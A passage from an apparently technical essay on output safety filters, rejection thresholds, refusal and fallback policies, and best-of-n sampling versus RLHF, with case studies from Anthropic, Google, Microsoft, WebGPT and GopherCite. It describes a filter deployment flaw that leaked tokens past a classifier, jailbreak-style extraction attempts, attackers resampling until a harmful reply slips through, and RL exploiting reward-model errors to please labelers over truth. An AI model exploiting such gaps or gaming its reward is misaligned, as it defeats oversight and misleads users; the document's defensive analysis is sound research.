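Here $\bar z_k$ is the probe's estimate of the log-odds of harm, averaged over the latest 16 tokens so that a single odd token can't end a reply, and $\tau$ is 1. A position with log-odds of 3 gets about 400 times the weight of one with −3. In a harmful exchange, training therefore concentrates on the passages where the estimate is high and mostly ignores the harmless opening. In a harmless exchange, the same weights heavily penalize any high estimate, which suits a filter that can't resume a reply after stopping it.

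Some services score the reply in chunks. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes two modes. The default holds back each chunk until it has passed the filter. The asynchronous mode shows text immediately, so the customer's application may have to remove some of it later. Microsoft recommends the default for uses such as public chatbots in regulated industries, though it is slower. *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page from Vercel, which makes web-development tools, lists slow streaming "in big chunks" as a common complaint that users report fixing with the asynchronous mode.

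Stopping a reply mid-stream also depends on deploying the filter correctly. During Anthropic's 2025 tests, a deployment mistake let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply. One report looked like a complete defeat of the filter until the researchers found this mistake.

### Drawing again, refusing or handing over

After a rejection, the software can sample another reply, as in the blue-sky example, but streaming makes this awkward. The user may have read half of the rejected reply, and the new one would have to replace text already on the screen.

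A refusal is quick and simple, but the user gets no answer. If the rejection was a false alarm, the user also loses a good reply that the model had already begun or finished. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, developers who use Claude through its API receive a refusal as a normal response with a category such as "cyber" and a short explanation.

The software can also pass the request to another model. Developers can choose this option, and it is the default for the Fable models in Anthropic's apps. If the classifier blocks a request before any output, the user waits through the failed attempt before seeing any text. If it interrupts a streamed reply, the second model continues from the text the user has already seen. Without streaming, the software discards the partial reply and the second model writes a new one.

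The apps notify the user of the switch and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays with the second model unless the user switches back. Users can turn off automatic switching. A block then pauses the conversation, and they can edit their message.

A handover can add expense as well as delay. Anthropic charges for any text the first model streamed before the block and, separately, for the second model's answer. If the block comes before any output, Anthropic charges only in certain categories, including biology, where it had measured few false positives as of September 2026, so customers don't pay for the early blocks that are most likely to be mistakes.

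Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns that re-sending a refused request to the same model usually brings another refusal. Once a conversation has fallen back to a second model, Anthropic's software sends later turns directly to that model for about an hour. In these systems, a rejection depends more on the conversation than on chance differences between drafts, which matters when deciding whether to draw again.

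### One filter in two kinds of conversation

Suppose a filter catches 95% of bad drafts and wrongly rejects 2% of good ones, and 1 in 1,000 drafts in ordinary conversations is bad. Out of 100,000 drafts, 100 are bad, and the filter rejects 95 of them. It also rejects 1,998 of the 99,900 good drafts. Only about 4.5% of the 2,093 rejected drafts are bad, even though the filter classifies about 98% of all drafts correctly.

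Drawing again after a rejection works well here. The next draft has a 98% chance of passing, and a draft that passes is almost certainly good, so the user gets an answer after a slightly longer wait. If the chatbot refused instead, about one user in fifty would get no answer, nearly always for no good reason.

Now suppose that 900 out of 1,000 drafts in a conversation are bad, perhaps because the user has phrased a harmful request in a way the model handles badly. The filter passes 45 of the bad drafts and 98 of the 100 good ones. If the software keeps drawing until a draft passes, the user sees a bad reply 45 times out of 143, or about 31% of the time. If it refuses after one rejection, the user sees a bad reply only when the first draft is bad and passes the filter, which happens 4.5% of the time.

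The filter multiplies the odds that a draft is bad by 0.05/0.98, or about one twentieth. The odds fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20,000 in the ordinary conversation, and from 9:1 to roughly 1:2 in the difficult one. Redrawing until a draft passes always delivers a reply with these filtered odds, so in the difficult conversation about a third of the replies are still bad.

| Rule after a rejection | Ordinary: bad reply shown | Ordinary: no reply | Difficult: bad reply shown | Difficult: no reply |
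|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse at once | 0.0050% | 2.1% | 4.5% | 86% |
| Draw once more, then refuse | 0.0051% | 0.04% | 8.4% | 73% |
| Draw until a draft passes | 0.0051% | 0% | 31% | 0% |

The software can't directly detect which kind of conversation it is in, but each rejection makes the difficult kind more likely, as with the easy and hard prompts earlier. If 1 conversation in 1,000 is difficult, the chance of being in one is about 4% after one rejection, 63% after two in a row and 99% after three. Redrawing once is therefore reasonable, since most first rejections are false alarms in ordinary conversations, but the software should stop drawing after a second rejection.

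These figures assume that the filter's errors are independent across drafts. Real scorers make systematic mistakes, such as the false positives that Welbl and colleagues found on text containing the word "gay". A scorer that misclassifies a chemistry student's homework as dangerous will probably reject every draft that answers it. Two rejections in a row can mean that the conversation is dangerous or that the scorer is wrong about the whole topic. In either case, another draft from the same model is unlikely to help. Handing the conversation to a less capable model at least gives the student an answer, and it limits what a malicious user can get.

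Redrawing works well when bad drafts are rare accidents and the score depends mainly on the draft's wording. If the score depends mainly on what the user asked for, refusing or handing over is better. Redrawing probably suits a filter for rude or garbled replies, while refusing or handing over probably suits one for weapons-related requests.

### Where to put the threshold

Raising the threshold $t$ catches more bad drafts and rejects more good ones. Let $b$ be the share of drafts that are bad, $m(t)$ the share of bad drafts that the filter misses, and $f(t)$ the share of good drafts that it rejects. If showing a bad reply does harm $H_{\text{bad}}$ and rejecting a good one does harm $H_{\text{false}}$, the expected harm per draft is

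$$b\,m(t)\,H_{\text{bad}} + (1-b)\,f(t)\,H_{\text{false}}.$$

Suppose a stricter setting of the same filter catches 99% of bad drafts instead of 95%, but wrongly rejects 10% of good ones instead of 2%. If 1 in 1,000 drafts is bad, the stricter setting catches 4 more bad drafts in every 100,000 and causes 7,992 more false alarms. The stricter setting is worthwhile only if a bad reply does at least about 2,000 times as much harm as a false alarm.

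For a model without RLHF, where half of the drafts might be bad, the same change catches 2,000 more bad drafts and causes 4,000 more false alarms. The stricter setting is then justified even if a bad reply is only twice as harmful as a false alarm.

The general rule compares how common a score $s$ is among bad drafts with how common it is among good ones. The filter should reject a draft when

$$\frac{p(s \mid \text{bad})}{p(s \mid \text{good})} > \frac{1-b}{b} \cdot \frac{H_{\text{false}}}{H_{\text{bad}}}.$$

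Suppose a bad reply is 50 times as harmful as a false alarm. Behind the trained model, the right-hand side is about 20, so the filter should reject only drafts whose scores are at least 20 times as common among bad drafts as among good ones. If half of the drafts were bad, the right-hand side would be 1/50, and the filter should accept only drafts whose scores are at least 50 times as common among good drafts as among bad ones. Both operators have the same scorer and care equally about harm, but the first can use a lenient threshold because RLHF has made bad drafts rare.

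An operator who removed the RLHF but kept the lenient filter would quickly notice the difference. With half of the drafts bad, about 1 in 20 accepted drafts would be bad, compared with about 1 in 20,000 with RLHF.

The harm of a false alarm depends on what the software does next. The user might wait a few seconds if it samples another response, get a slightly weaker answer if it switches to a replacement, or get no answer if it refuses. An operator can justify a stricter threshold when false alarms do little harm.

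In practice, nobody has reliable numbers for the harms, and $b$ is also hard to measure. Sharma and colleagues instead set limits on false positives. They allowed their system at most 0.5 percentage points more than the unguarded model on multi-turn WildChat conversations. The limit was 5% on single-turn WildChat queries, and 5 points above the unguarded model on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that look risky. Within those limits, they chose the thresholds that caught the most attempts to extract harmful information. They therefore didn't have to state how much harm a bad reply does, although choosing a limit of 0.5% rather than 5% still implies an estimate.

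Averages over all traffic can hide false alarms that mainly affect a few groups of users. Sharma and colleagues note that the increase in false positives was more noticeable on questions about chemistry, the subject their classifier covered. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which describes scorers for Google's models, measures false positives separately on "hard negatives", meaning harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

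### What Anthropic's classifiers cost

Sharma and colleagues wrote a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about which content to allow and which to block. They had a language model generate prompts and replies to fit these rules, then trained their classifiers on those examples. For chemical weapons, the rules allow explaining high-school chemistry and block help with acquiring restricted chemicals.

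The first version was designed for robustness above all else and refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, which is too much for any chat company to deploy. The next version had a longer list of permitted content, recalibrated thresholds and smaller classifiers. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The refusal figure comes from 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals.

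After RLHF and the rest of its training, Claude behaved well with ordinary users but resisted only 14% of thousands of automated attempts to extract chemical-weapons information. Adding the classifiers raised the share blocked to over 95%. These attempts resemble the difficult conversation in the example, and Anthropic's system halts the reply instead of drawing another.

Cunningham and colleagues reduce computation by scoring in two stages. A scorer that needs little computation checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate scorer. The first stage can raise many false alarms because each one adds only a little computation and the user never notices. Their table compares four systems and gives their computation relative to the older pair of classifiers, not the chatbot.

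| System | Computation | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Input classifier and output classifier | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one on about 10% of traffic | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier on about 5.5% of traffic | 3.5% | 0.050% |

In the version with two classifiers, the small one accounted for 77% of the compute because it processed all the traffic. The probe nearly eliminates that compute. When the probe escalates an exchange, the final score is a weighted average of the probe's score and the classifier's, with 55% of the weight on the probe. Combining them works well because their mistakes overlap less than those of two separate classifiers. If the older pair of classifiers still added about 23.7% to the chatbot's compute, as in 2025, the final system would add less than 1%.

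The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, when the system ran in "shadow" mode, where it scored real queries without acting on the scores. About 1 in 110 of the exchanges that the probe escalated would have ended in a refusal. The 0.05% includes correct refusals, so the false-alarm rate must be lower. If the system caught 95% of harmful queries, at most 1 query in about 1,900 was harmful under its rules, which cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

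The Gemini probes use two thresholds for a similar purpose. The software consults a language model, which uses more compute than the probe, only when the probe's score falls between the two thresholds. The operator controls the extra compute by widening or narrowing the gap.

### Thresholds that customers can set

Google and Microsoft let the companies that build on their models choose how strict the filter is. Google's *Safety settings* lists categories such as harassment, hate speech and dangerous content. For each, a developer can turn the filter off or block content whose probability of being unsafe is high, at least medium, or at least low. The developer console labels these three blocking levels "Block few", "Block some" and "Block most".

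The adjustable filter is off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models. Google cites "the model's inherent safety", which takes the argument for a lenient threshold to its limit. If training has made bad drafts rare enough, the filter may cause more trouble than it prevents. Developers cannot turn off some protections, such as those for child safety. *Safety and content filters*, Google's equivalent page for cloud customers, also gives the default as off, but one technical passage still lists it as medium, presumably a holdover from earlier models.

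These settings depend only on how likely the content is to be unsafe, but a threshold should also depend on how severe the harm would be. Google compares the sentences "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first might get the higher probability of being unsafe, although many people would consider the second more severe. By the rule above, a draft with a small chance of doing great harm can deserve rejection more than one that is probably a little offensive. Google's cloud service therefore has a method that adds a separate severity score and blocks a reply if either score reaches the chosen level.

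When the filter blocks a reply, Google's software removes the text and reports the reason. It does not give the model feedback or generate another reply, so a developer who wants one has to send the request again.

Microsoft uses a stricter default. Its classifiers grade content about hate, sex, violence and self-harm as safe, low, medium or high in severity. As of 2024, the default filter blocked anything graded medium or high, in both prompts and replies, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering with Azure AI Studio*. Customers can move the threshold in either direction, but they need approval to turn any of the filters off, according to *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*.

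One filter can't suit every application. Google gives the example of a video game, whose developer may accept dialogue that the filter rates as dangerous. Each error does a different amount of harm in a war game than in a school tutor, and the customer knows more about that harm than the company that trained the model. But the customer usually knows less about the error rates, and a label like "Block some" doesn't specify them.

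### Deliberately broad filters in 2026

Anthropic has used stricter filters on recent models where a miss could do great harm. In June 2026, it released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. It acknowledged that these were "stricter than would be ideal" and would sometimes block harmless requests. In early data, more than 95% of sessions had no fallback to another model. That leaves up to 5% of sessions with a fallback, much more than the 0.05% of queries that the weapons classifier flagged, although the two figures aren't directly comparable because a session can contain many queries.

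Biology had the broadest filter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch because misuse could be catastrophic and waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. The fallback to Claude Opus made this more acceptable. People with innocent questions still got an answer, which Anthropic considered a much better experience than a refusal, and people with bad intentions got less help than Fable could have given them.

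In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained it. Biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. A better scorer can reduce false alarms without missing more bad drafts, but it isn't clear how far that happened here. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still "generally" flags harmful and dual-use research (work that could serve good or bad ends), so it may miss some that the old one caught.

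Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, describes the same trade-off in cybersecurity. A probe screens all traffic and escalates anything related to cybersecurity, and a trained classifier then helps decide whether to block it. Because the model is more capable, Anthropic chose a "wider safety margin", so the system also blocks some requests that are probably harmless. The classifiers caught all the harmful examples in Anthropic's own test. They blocked much less defensive programming work than Fable 5's classifiers did, but more than those of the less capable Opus 5.

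For most cybersecurity tasks, Fable 5.1's filter now blocks requests and passes them to another model, Opus 4.8. The classifiers fired so consistently in Anthropic's capability tests that Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on these tasks. The filter is still lenient on other subjects. Operators can set a separate threshold for each kind of harm, and the case for very strict thresholds depends on how bad the worst failures could be.

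Users also need to know that the filter exists. When Fable 5 launched, some of its safeguards acted without notifying users, and Anthropic soon apologised. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the statement, in which the company explained that hidden safeguards could be narrower and cause very few false positives. Visible safeguards are easier to probe for weaknesses, so they have to cover more, and Anthropic expected more false positives until it had improved the classifiers. It still decided that users should know about the safeguards.

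## Best-of-n on top of an RLHF-trained model

A lenient filter only removes bad replies. An operator can use best-of-n to try to improve replies that would have passed the filter, even after RLHF. The benefit depends on how much the drafts for a prompt differ in quality and whether the scorer ranks the better ones higher.

### What RLHF leaves to select from

Suppose that the quality of the drafts for a prompt follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that their scores, also normal, have a correlation of $\rho$ with quality. A perfect scorer has $\rho = 1$, and one that guesses has $\rho = 0$. Best-of-n then improves on a single draft by an average of

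$$\rho\,\sigma\,m_n,$$

where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from $N(0,1)$. It is 1.03 for 4 drafts, 1.77 for 16 and 2.34 for 64. For a prompt like "What is 2 + 2?", all the drafts are about equally good, so $\sigma$ is close to zero and extra drafts are a waste.

RLHF can reduce both $\sigma$ and $\rho$. In the earlier worked example, training raised the mean score without changing the spread, but real training often makes the drafts more alike. Suppose it raises mean quality from 0 to 1 and halves the standard deviation from 1 to 0.5. With a perfect scorer, the average quality of the reply shown is:

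| Drafts | Untrained policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.51 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 2.17 |

Best-of-n improves the trained policy at every $n$, but an operator who will draw 64 drafts anyway would do better here without the training. Selection can therefore help a trained model even when training makes the selected output worse.

The correlation $\rho$ can fall because RLHF has already made drafts with low reward-model scores rare. The reward model can't detect much of the remaining variation in quality, so its scores don't help much in choosing among the drafts that are left.

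### WebGPT

OpenAI ran an early test of both methods in *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), which fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. At each step the model read a description of the current page and issued a command, such as to run a search, follow a link or quote a passage. After it finished browsing, it wrote an answer that cited the passages it had quoted.

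The model first learned to imitate about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser. The team also collected about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers and trained a reward model on roughly 16,000 of them. They then tried using the reward model for reinforcement learning with PPO and a KL penalty, and for best-of-n with 4, 16 or 64 answers.

For the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, human judges preferred the best-of-64 answers to the imitation-trained model's single answers 68% of the time, and the RL model's answers to those same single answers 58% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, those rates correspond to leads of 0.75 and 0.32 points, so selection gained more than twice as much as RL. Selection also changed the policy much less. The team stopped RL at a divergence of about 12 nats over a whole browsing session, while best-of-64 can't exceed about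 3.2 nats.

Applying best-of-n to the RL model was hardly better than applying it to the imitation-trained one, so the team left RL out of its main system. People preferred that system's best-of-64 answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

If the combination was about as good as best-of-64 alone, selection still improved on the RL model's single answers by about 0.43 points, which corresponds to a preference rate of 61%. RL added very little to what best-of-64 achieved without it.

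Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons why selection beat RL:

- Sixty-four attempts use far more computation than one.
- The web is unpredictable, and with many attempts the model can visit many more sites before the reward model picks the answer that turned out best.
- Most of the reward model's training data came from the imitation-trained model and from best-of-n, so its scores may have been less reliable on the answers that RL produced.
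- RL needs careful tuning, which best-of-n doesn't.

They offer two explanations for why the combination added so little. RL and best-of-n were optimising the same reward model, whose errors RL in particular could exploit. RL also reduced the policy's entropy (how unpredictable its choices are), so repeated attempts explored less.

They also warn that the comparison depends on the baseline. Just tuning the imitation-trained model's sampling temperature and number of passes over the demonstrations closed much of the gap they had originally seen between it and the RL model. A less careful study could have credited RL with an improvement that better imitation training would also have produced. However, they tried only a couple of stopping points for RL on the largest model, because human evaluations were noisy and expensive, so more tuning might have improved the RL model too.

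RL was clearly useful only when the computation available for each question was limited. A best-of-64 answer required the model to research and answer the question 64 times.

### GopherCite and Sparrow

A few months later, DeepMind tested both methods on GopherCite, a system that supports each answer with a word-for-word quotation from a web page. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz et al., 2022), people rated whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it. The table gives the percentage of answers that met both conditions. Questions in NaturalQuestions mostly have short factual answers, while those in ELI5 need explanations.

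| Method | NaturalQuestions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, one answer | 50.4 | 36.4 |
| RL model, one answer | 60.9 | 46.3 |
| Supervised model, best of 64 | 80.0 | 57.9 |
| RL model, best-of-n | 74.8 (n = 64) | 66.9 (n = 16) |

Selection improved the RL model's results by 14 percentage points on NaturalQuestions and 21 on ELI5. With selection in place, RL helped less reliably. It lowered results by 5 points on NaturalQuestions and raised them by 9 on ELI5. Both of these differences are uncertain, because the test sets had only 115 and 121 questions and the 90% confidence intervals extend about 6 to 8 points either way. On ELI5, though, the RL model stayed ahead for every number of drafts tested.

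Menick and colleagues suspect that RL made the answers less varied, so best-of-n had less to choose from. They also point out that their RL training used a higher proportion of ELI5 questions. That alone could explain why RL did worse on NaturalQuestions, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

More drafts didn't always help either. On ELI5, raters found a smaller share of the RL model's selected answers plausible as the number of drafts grew.

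The team also tried having the system reply "I don't know" when the reward model's score fell below a fixed threshold. When the system attempted 70% of the questions, more than 90% of its answers on NaturalQuestions and more than 80% on ELI5 were plausible and supported. The reward model was unusually well suited to a fixed threshold because it was trained to predict absolute ratings as well as the preferred answer in each pair.

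DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, announced later in 2022, also combined RL with reranking, another name for best-of-n. According to the newsletter summary *Google’s Rule-Respecting Chatbot*, its training used one classifier to predict which reply people would prefer and another to predict whether a reply broke one of 23 rules. Participants who tried to trick Sparrow into breaking the rules succeeded 8% of the time. The rate for the original dialogue model was roughly three times that according to DeepMind (2022), but 20% according to the newsletter. On factual questions, raters found 78% of Sparrow's answers plausible and supported by evidence, compared with 61% for the original model.

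These figures compare the whole system with a model that had neither RL nor reranking, so the improvement could have come mostly from either. GopherCite provides better evidence of how much each part contributes.

### Why drafts become more alike

The two explanations for WebGPT's result are easier to test on programming tasks, because test cases can replace the reward model. If best-of-n still helps less after RL, errors in a shared reward model can't be the main reason.

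In *The Best of N Worlds* (2025), Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model with RL on programming problems. They measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ drafts is correct. With a perfect checker, this is also the success rate of best-of-k.

| Test set | Model | pass@1 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | Before RL | 21.1% | 54.1% |
| CodeContests | After RL | 25.7% | 51.6% |
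| LiveCodeBench | Before RL | 21.1% | 51.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | After RL | 26.8% | 49.3% |

RL improved the first draft but slightly reduced the chance of finding a correct draft among 128. The entropy of the drafts also moved towards zero. These models learned from test results instead of human preferences, so the numbers don't apply directly to RLHF, but they show that selecting among drafts can become less useful even when the scorer is nearly perfect.

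The average success rate can rise while pass@128 falls if training helps on problems the model could already solve and hurts on ones it rarely solved. For example, if training raises the success rate on one problem from 20% to 40% and lowers it on another from 2% to 0.1%, the average for one draft rises from 11% to 20%. But the chance of solving the harder problem within 128 drafts drops from 92% to 12%, and the chance of solving the easier one was already close to 100%.

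The ideal RLHF solution would never lower pass@128, because on every prompt it makes the highest-reward replies at least as likely as they were before training. The drop must therefore come from how training changes a real network, which uses the same weights for every prompt.

*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) has evidence of this spillover. RL reduced the variety of answers on average, and reduced it even more on questions the model hadn't yet solved, where an operator would most want the drafts to differ.

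Less variety may not fully explain why RL models fall behind at large $k$. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) replaced only a few token choices in a model's drafts on competition mathematics, which recovered most of the accuracy that RL had added and kept more variety than the RL model had. Much of the loss of variety therefore seems unnecessary, but the study does not establish that this loss causes RL models to fall behind. Wang and Ying, whose work is discussed in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), report that RL's advantage over best-of-n can also shrink or reverse with many samples in image generation.

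In RLHF itself, the strength of the KL penalty strongly affects how varied the replies are. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds a second reward for novelty during training. At the same KL setting, this produced more varied text than ordinary RLHF without lowering the reward model's scores. However, replies can vary in wording without varying in quality. Many measures of text diversity would rate ten paraphrases of one wrong answer as diverse, but best-of-n would have no good answer to pick.

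### Training for the selection to come

Ordinary RL rewards a policy for the average quality of its drafts, which is the wrong target if the chatbot shows only the best of several. Suppose a coding model can write in a safe style that always passes 60% of the tests, or a risky style that passes all of them 30% of the time and none otherwise. With one draft, the safe style averages 60% and the risky style 30%. With best-of-8, the safe style still averages 60%, but the risky style averages 94%, because all eight drafts fail only 6% of the time.

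Nakano and colleagues had proposed adapting RL to best-of-n as future research. Bagirov and colleagues do this by training for max@k, the expected reward of the best of $k$ drafts. They sample $n$ drafts for a problem, consider every possible group of $k$ among them, and give each group the reward of its best member. Draft $i$ gets the credit

$$\tilde r_i = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{k}} \sum_{\substack{I \ni i \\ |I| = k}} \max_{j \in I} r_j,$$

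which adds up the rewards of all the groups that contain it and divides by the total number of groups. If four drafts have rewards of 0, 0.2, 0.3 and 1, and $k = 2$, their credits are 0.25, 0.25, 0.27 and 0.50. The complete failure gets the same credit as the draft that passed a fifth of the tests. Training therefore has little reason to prefer cautious mediocrity to an ambitious attempt that failed.

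Their full method also corrects for slight policy changes that occur while training reuses a batch of drafts. The next table gives the average share of tests passed by one draft and by the best of 128.

| Training | CodeContests, 1 draft | CodeContests, best of 128 | LiveCodeBench, 1 draft | LiveCodeBench, best of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | 31.7% | 71.0% | 26.6% | 59.8% |
| Ordinary RL, one pass | 40.1% | 70.1% | 34.3% | 60.8% |
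| Ordinary RL, four passes | 40.4% | 70.3% | 34.7% | 62.7% |
| RL for max@k, one pass | 37.0% | 71.8% | 33.8% | 61.6% |

All three RL runs in the table reuse each batch of drafts in the same way. With one pass over the training problems, the trade is modest, as max@k training gains about 1 to 2 points at 128 drafts and loses half a point to 3 points on a single draft. On LiveCodeBench, ordinary RL with four passes did better than max@k training with one, so RL doesn't inevitably damage best-of-n, and some of the reported damage may depend on how and for how long developers train.

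Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (*InfAlign*, 2024) used learned reward models and tested dialogue, which is closer to chatbot use, as well as summaries. They prove that training for any selection procedure is equivalent to ordinary RLHF with a suitably transformed reward. A developer can therefore keep the usual training software and change only the reward scores.

The method first draws 100 drafts per prompt from the reference policy. It then replaces a new draft's score with $u$, the share of those drafts that it beats. For best-of-4, the training reward is $e^{10u}$. Moving a draft from the 90th percentile to the top increases this reward about 55 times as much as moving it from the 50th to the 60th. If the reward were $u$ itself, the two increases would be equal. The policy learns to produce occasional excellent drafts, since best-of-4 will discard the others.

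When both the trained model and the reference model used best-of-4, this method's win rate was up to 3% higher than the best alternative's on helpfulness and up to 8% higher on summaries. The judge was a larger model whose choices matched human preferences about 77% of the time, about as often as people agree with each other on these tasks.

Balashankar and colleagues also reverse the transformation to defend against users who repeat a harmful request until one reply gets through. The worst of several drafts matters in that case, so the reward is $-e^{-10u}$, which focuses training on improving the lowest-scoring drafts. This improved the win rate by up to 5% when each model was judged by its worst draft. A chatbot may need both transformations, because an attacker looks for the worst draft, while the operator picks the best of several to answer an ordinary question.

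A different approach is to add variety before RL starts. In *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026), versions of a 4-billion-parameter model were first trained on deliberately varied solutions. After RL, they had pass@64 scores between 15.4 and 18.0 on a difficult held-out set. The best model first trained on ordinary samples scored 12.3, and the one that went straight to RL scored 11.4.

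### Reusing the reward model or training another scorer

The easiest scorer to obtain for best-of-n is the reward model from RLHF, which the developer already has. Its scores reflect what people said they preferred, but RLHF has already trained the chatbot to avoid most of the bad drafts to which the reward model gives low scores.

Suppose 20% of a model's drafts are bad before RLHF, and the reward model detects 90% of them. Training makes the detectable ones 50 times rarer and doesn't affect the rest. The share of bad drafts falls to 2.36%, made up of 0.36% that the reward model detects and 2% that it misses. A filter that reuses the reward model can remove at most the 0.36%.

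A new scorer that also misses one bad draft in ten, but whose misses are unrelated to the reward model's, would leave only about 0.24%. One that misses three in ten, also independently, would leave about 0.7%. If the new scorer misses one in ten overall but half of the drafts that the reward model missed, about 1% remain. In this example, a less accurate scorer with independent errors is more useful than a more accurate one whose errors overlap with the reward model's.

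A developer can measure the overlap by asking people to label drafts and computing

$$\frac{P(\text{second scorer misses} \mid \text{first scorer misses})}{P(\text{second scorer misses})}$$

over the bad ones. Independent errors give a ratio of 1. On drafts from before RLHF, the scorer with half of the overlap gives 5, and a copy of the reward model gives 10. The drafts should also include some from the trained policy, because RLHF can produce kinds of bad reply that were too rare to matter before.

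WebGPT has some indirect evidence on this. Nakano and colleagues trained a second, "validation" reward model on a separate part of the comparisons. It predicted human preferences well for best-of-n answers selected by the first reward model, but not when they used RL. Separate training data was not enough to make the second model a reliable check on the RL policy. One likely reason is that both reward models had learned mostly from answers that RL had not produced, so the RL policy's answers were unfamiliar to both.

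Blind spots can also come from the people who label the data. Nakano and colleagues found that their procedure encouraged the model to pick references that labelers would find convincing, even if those gave an unfair picture of the evidence, and that labelers had trouble spotting subtle fabrications. A second reward model trained on the same labelers' judgements would probably have the same weakness, even with different weights.

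GopherCite shows how large the gap between supported and true answers can be. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Raters marked the answer as plausible and supported, although it is false. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, 59% of the supervised model's best-of-16 answers were plausible and supported, but only 22% were both true and informative. The original Gopher model, without this training or selection, scored 21% on truth and informativeness. Drawing more drafts would not have fixed this, because the reward model had learned to reward support rather than truth.

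A scorer is more likely to have different blind spots from the reward model if it learned a different task from different labels. Anthropic's weapons classifiers, for example, learned from written rules about content rather than from people's preferences between replies. Running code or looking up a citation can also catch errors that a reward model misses. The quotation in the Red Bull answer was accurate, so a scorer would have to check the claim against what energy drinks do.

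## Using rejection sampling instead of RLHF

An operator who applies best-of-n to an RLHF-trained model selects among drafts that are mostly good already. Without RLHF, all the improvement must come from selection, which can succeed only if the model writes good replies at least occasionally, the operator has enough computation to find one on every request, and the scorer ranks the highest-scoring drafts correctly.

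### What selection needs

A filter can't improve a draft, so the model has to write a good reply before the software can show it. In the discussion under Buck's post on RLHF, Lawrence Chan pointed out that in principle this is only a matter of time. A language model gives every token some probability, so enough sampling would eventually produce any reply that an RLHF-trained model could write. (Top-p sampling is an exception, because it rules out unlikely tokens completely.)

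In practice, finding an acceptable draft can take far too long. Suppose a good answer to a medical question has to be accurate, mention the main risk and avoid rambling. If the untrained model meets each requirement in one draft out of ten, independently, only one draft in 1,000 meets all three. A fourth requirement, met just as rarely, would make it one in 10,000.

Replacing RLHF with rejection sampling also changes what the scorer has to do. A lenient filter only needs a scorer that can tell the worst few percent of drafts from the rest. Best-of-1,000 sampling typically shows the user a draft from the top 0.1%, so its scorer has to rank excellent drafts correctly. Accuracy on ordinary pairs is weak evidence that a scorer can do this, because if annotators compare randomly drawn drafts, both drafts come from the top 0.1% in only one pair in a million.

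### The cost argument of 2022

In a comment on the same post, Sam Marks described a toy model he had worked out with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas. It treats a language model as a weighted mixture of components, including one that makes replies true and persuasive and one that makes them only persuasive. Marks used it mainly to discuss distorted scores, but it also illustrates cost if persuasiveness stands for a quality the developer really wants.

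Reinforcement learning can put all the weight on the most persuasive component, which raises the average persuasiveness of replies to that component's mean, $\mu_C$. Filtering leaves the weights unchanged, so it relies on sampling a sufficiently persuasive reply by chance. Marks estimated that matching the RL model's average would take on the order of $e^{\mu_C^2}$ drafts.

Suppose three components have equal weights and standard deviations of 1, and the two that affect persuasiveness have means of 1 and 3. Drafts then have a mean persuasiveness of 1.33 and a standard deviation of 0.47, and about one in 4,900 reaches the RL model's average of 3. If both means double, the RL model's average rises to 6, and only one unfiltered draft in 1.3 trillion reaches it. This happens because the tail of the distribution thins so quickly, which also made high mean scores hard to reach in the earlier worked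 example.

Chan wrote that RL on real models often finds replies 30 or more nats away from the base distribution, and that nobody will ever run best-of-$e^{30}$, which would take about $10^{13}$ drafts per reply. Chai, a chatbot company with about 5,000 GPUs, serves 1.2 trillion tokens a day. At 400 tokens per draft, its whole system would need roughly a decade to produce one such reply.

That figure overstates what a replacement needs. Citing measurements by Leo Gao and colleagues, Chan noted elsewhere in the thread that when RL and best-of-n reach the same reward-model score, the RL policy has moved significantly further from the original model. The figure $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the minimum number of drafts needed to copy the RL policy exactly, including changes that don't raise the score. If RLHF taught a model to open every reply with a phrase it used to write once in 100 drafts, this alone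 would add 4.6 nats to the KL divergence. An exact copy would need 100 times as many drafts, but a filter that only had to match the score could ignore the phrase.

In WebGPT, human judges preferred best-of-64 to the RL policy, even though RL had moved the policy by about 12 nats, which would suggest needing $e^{12}$, or about 163,000, drafts to match it. An operator should therefore estimate the number of drafts from the score to be matched, not from the divergence after RL.

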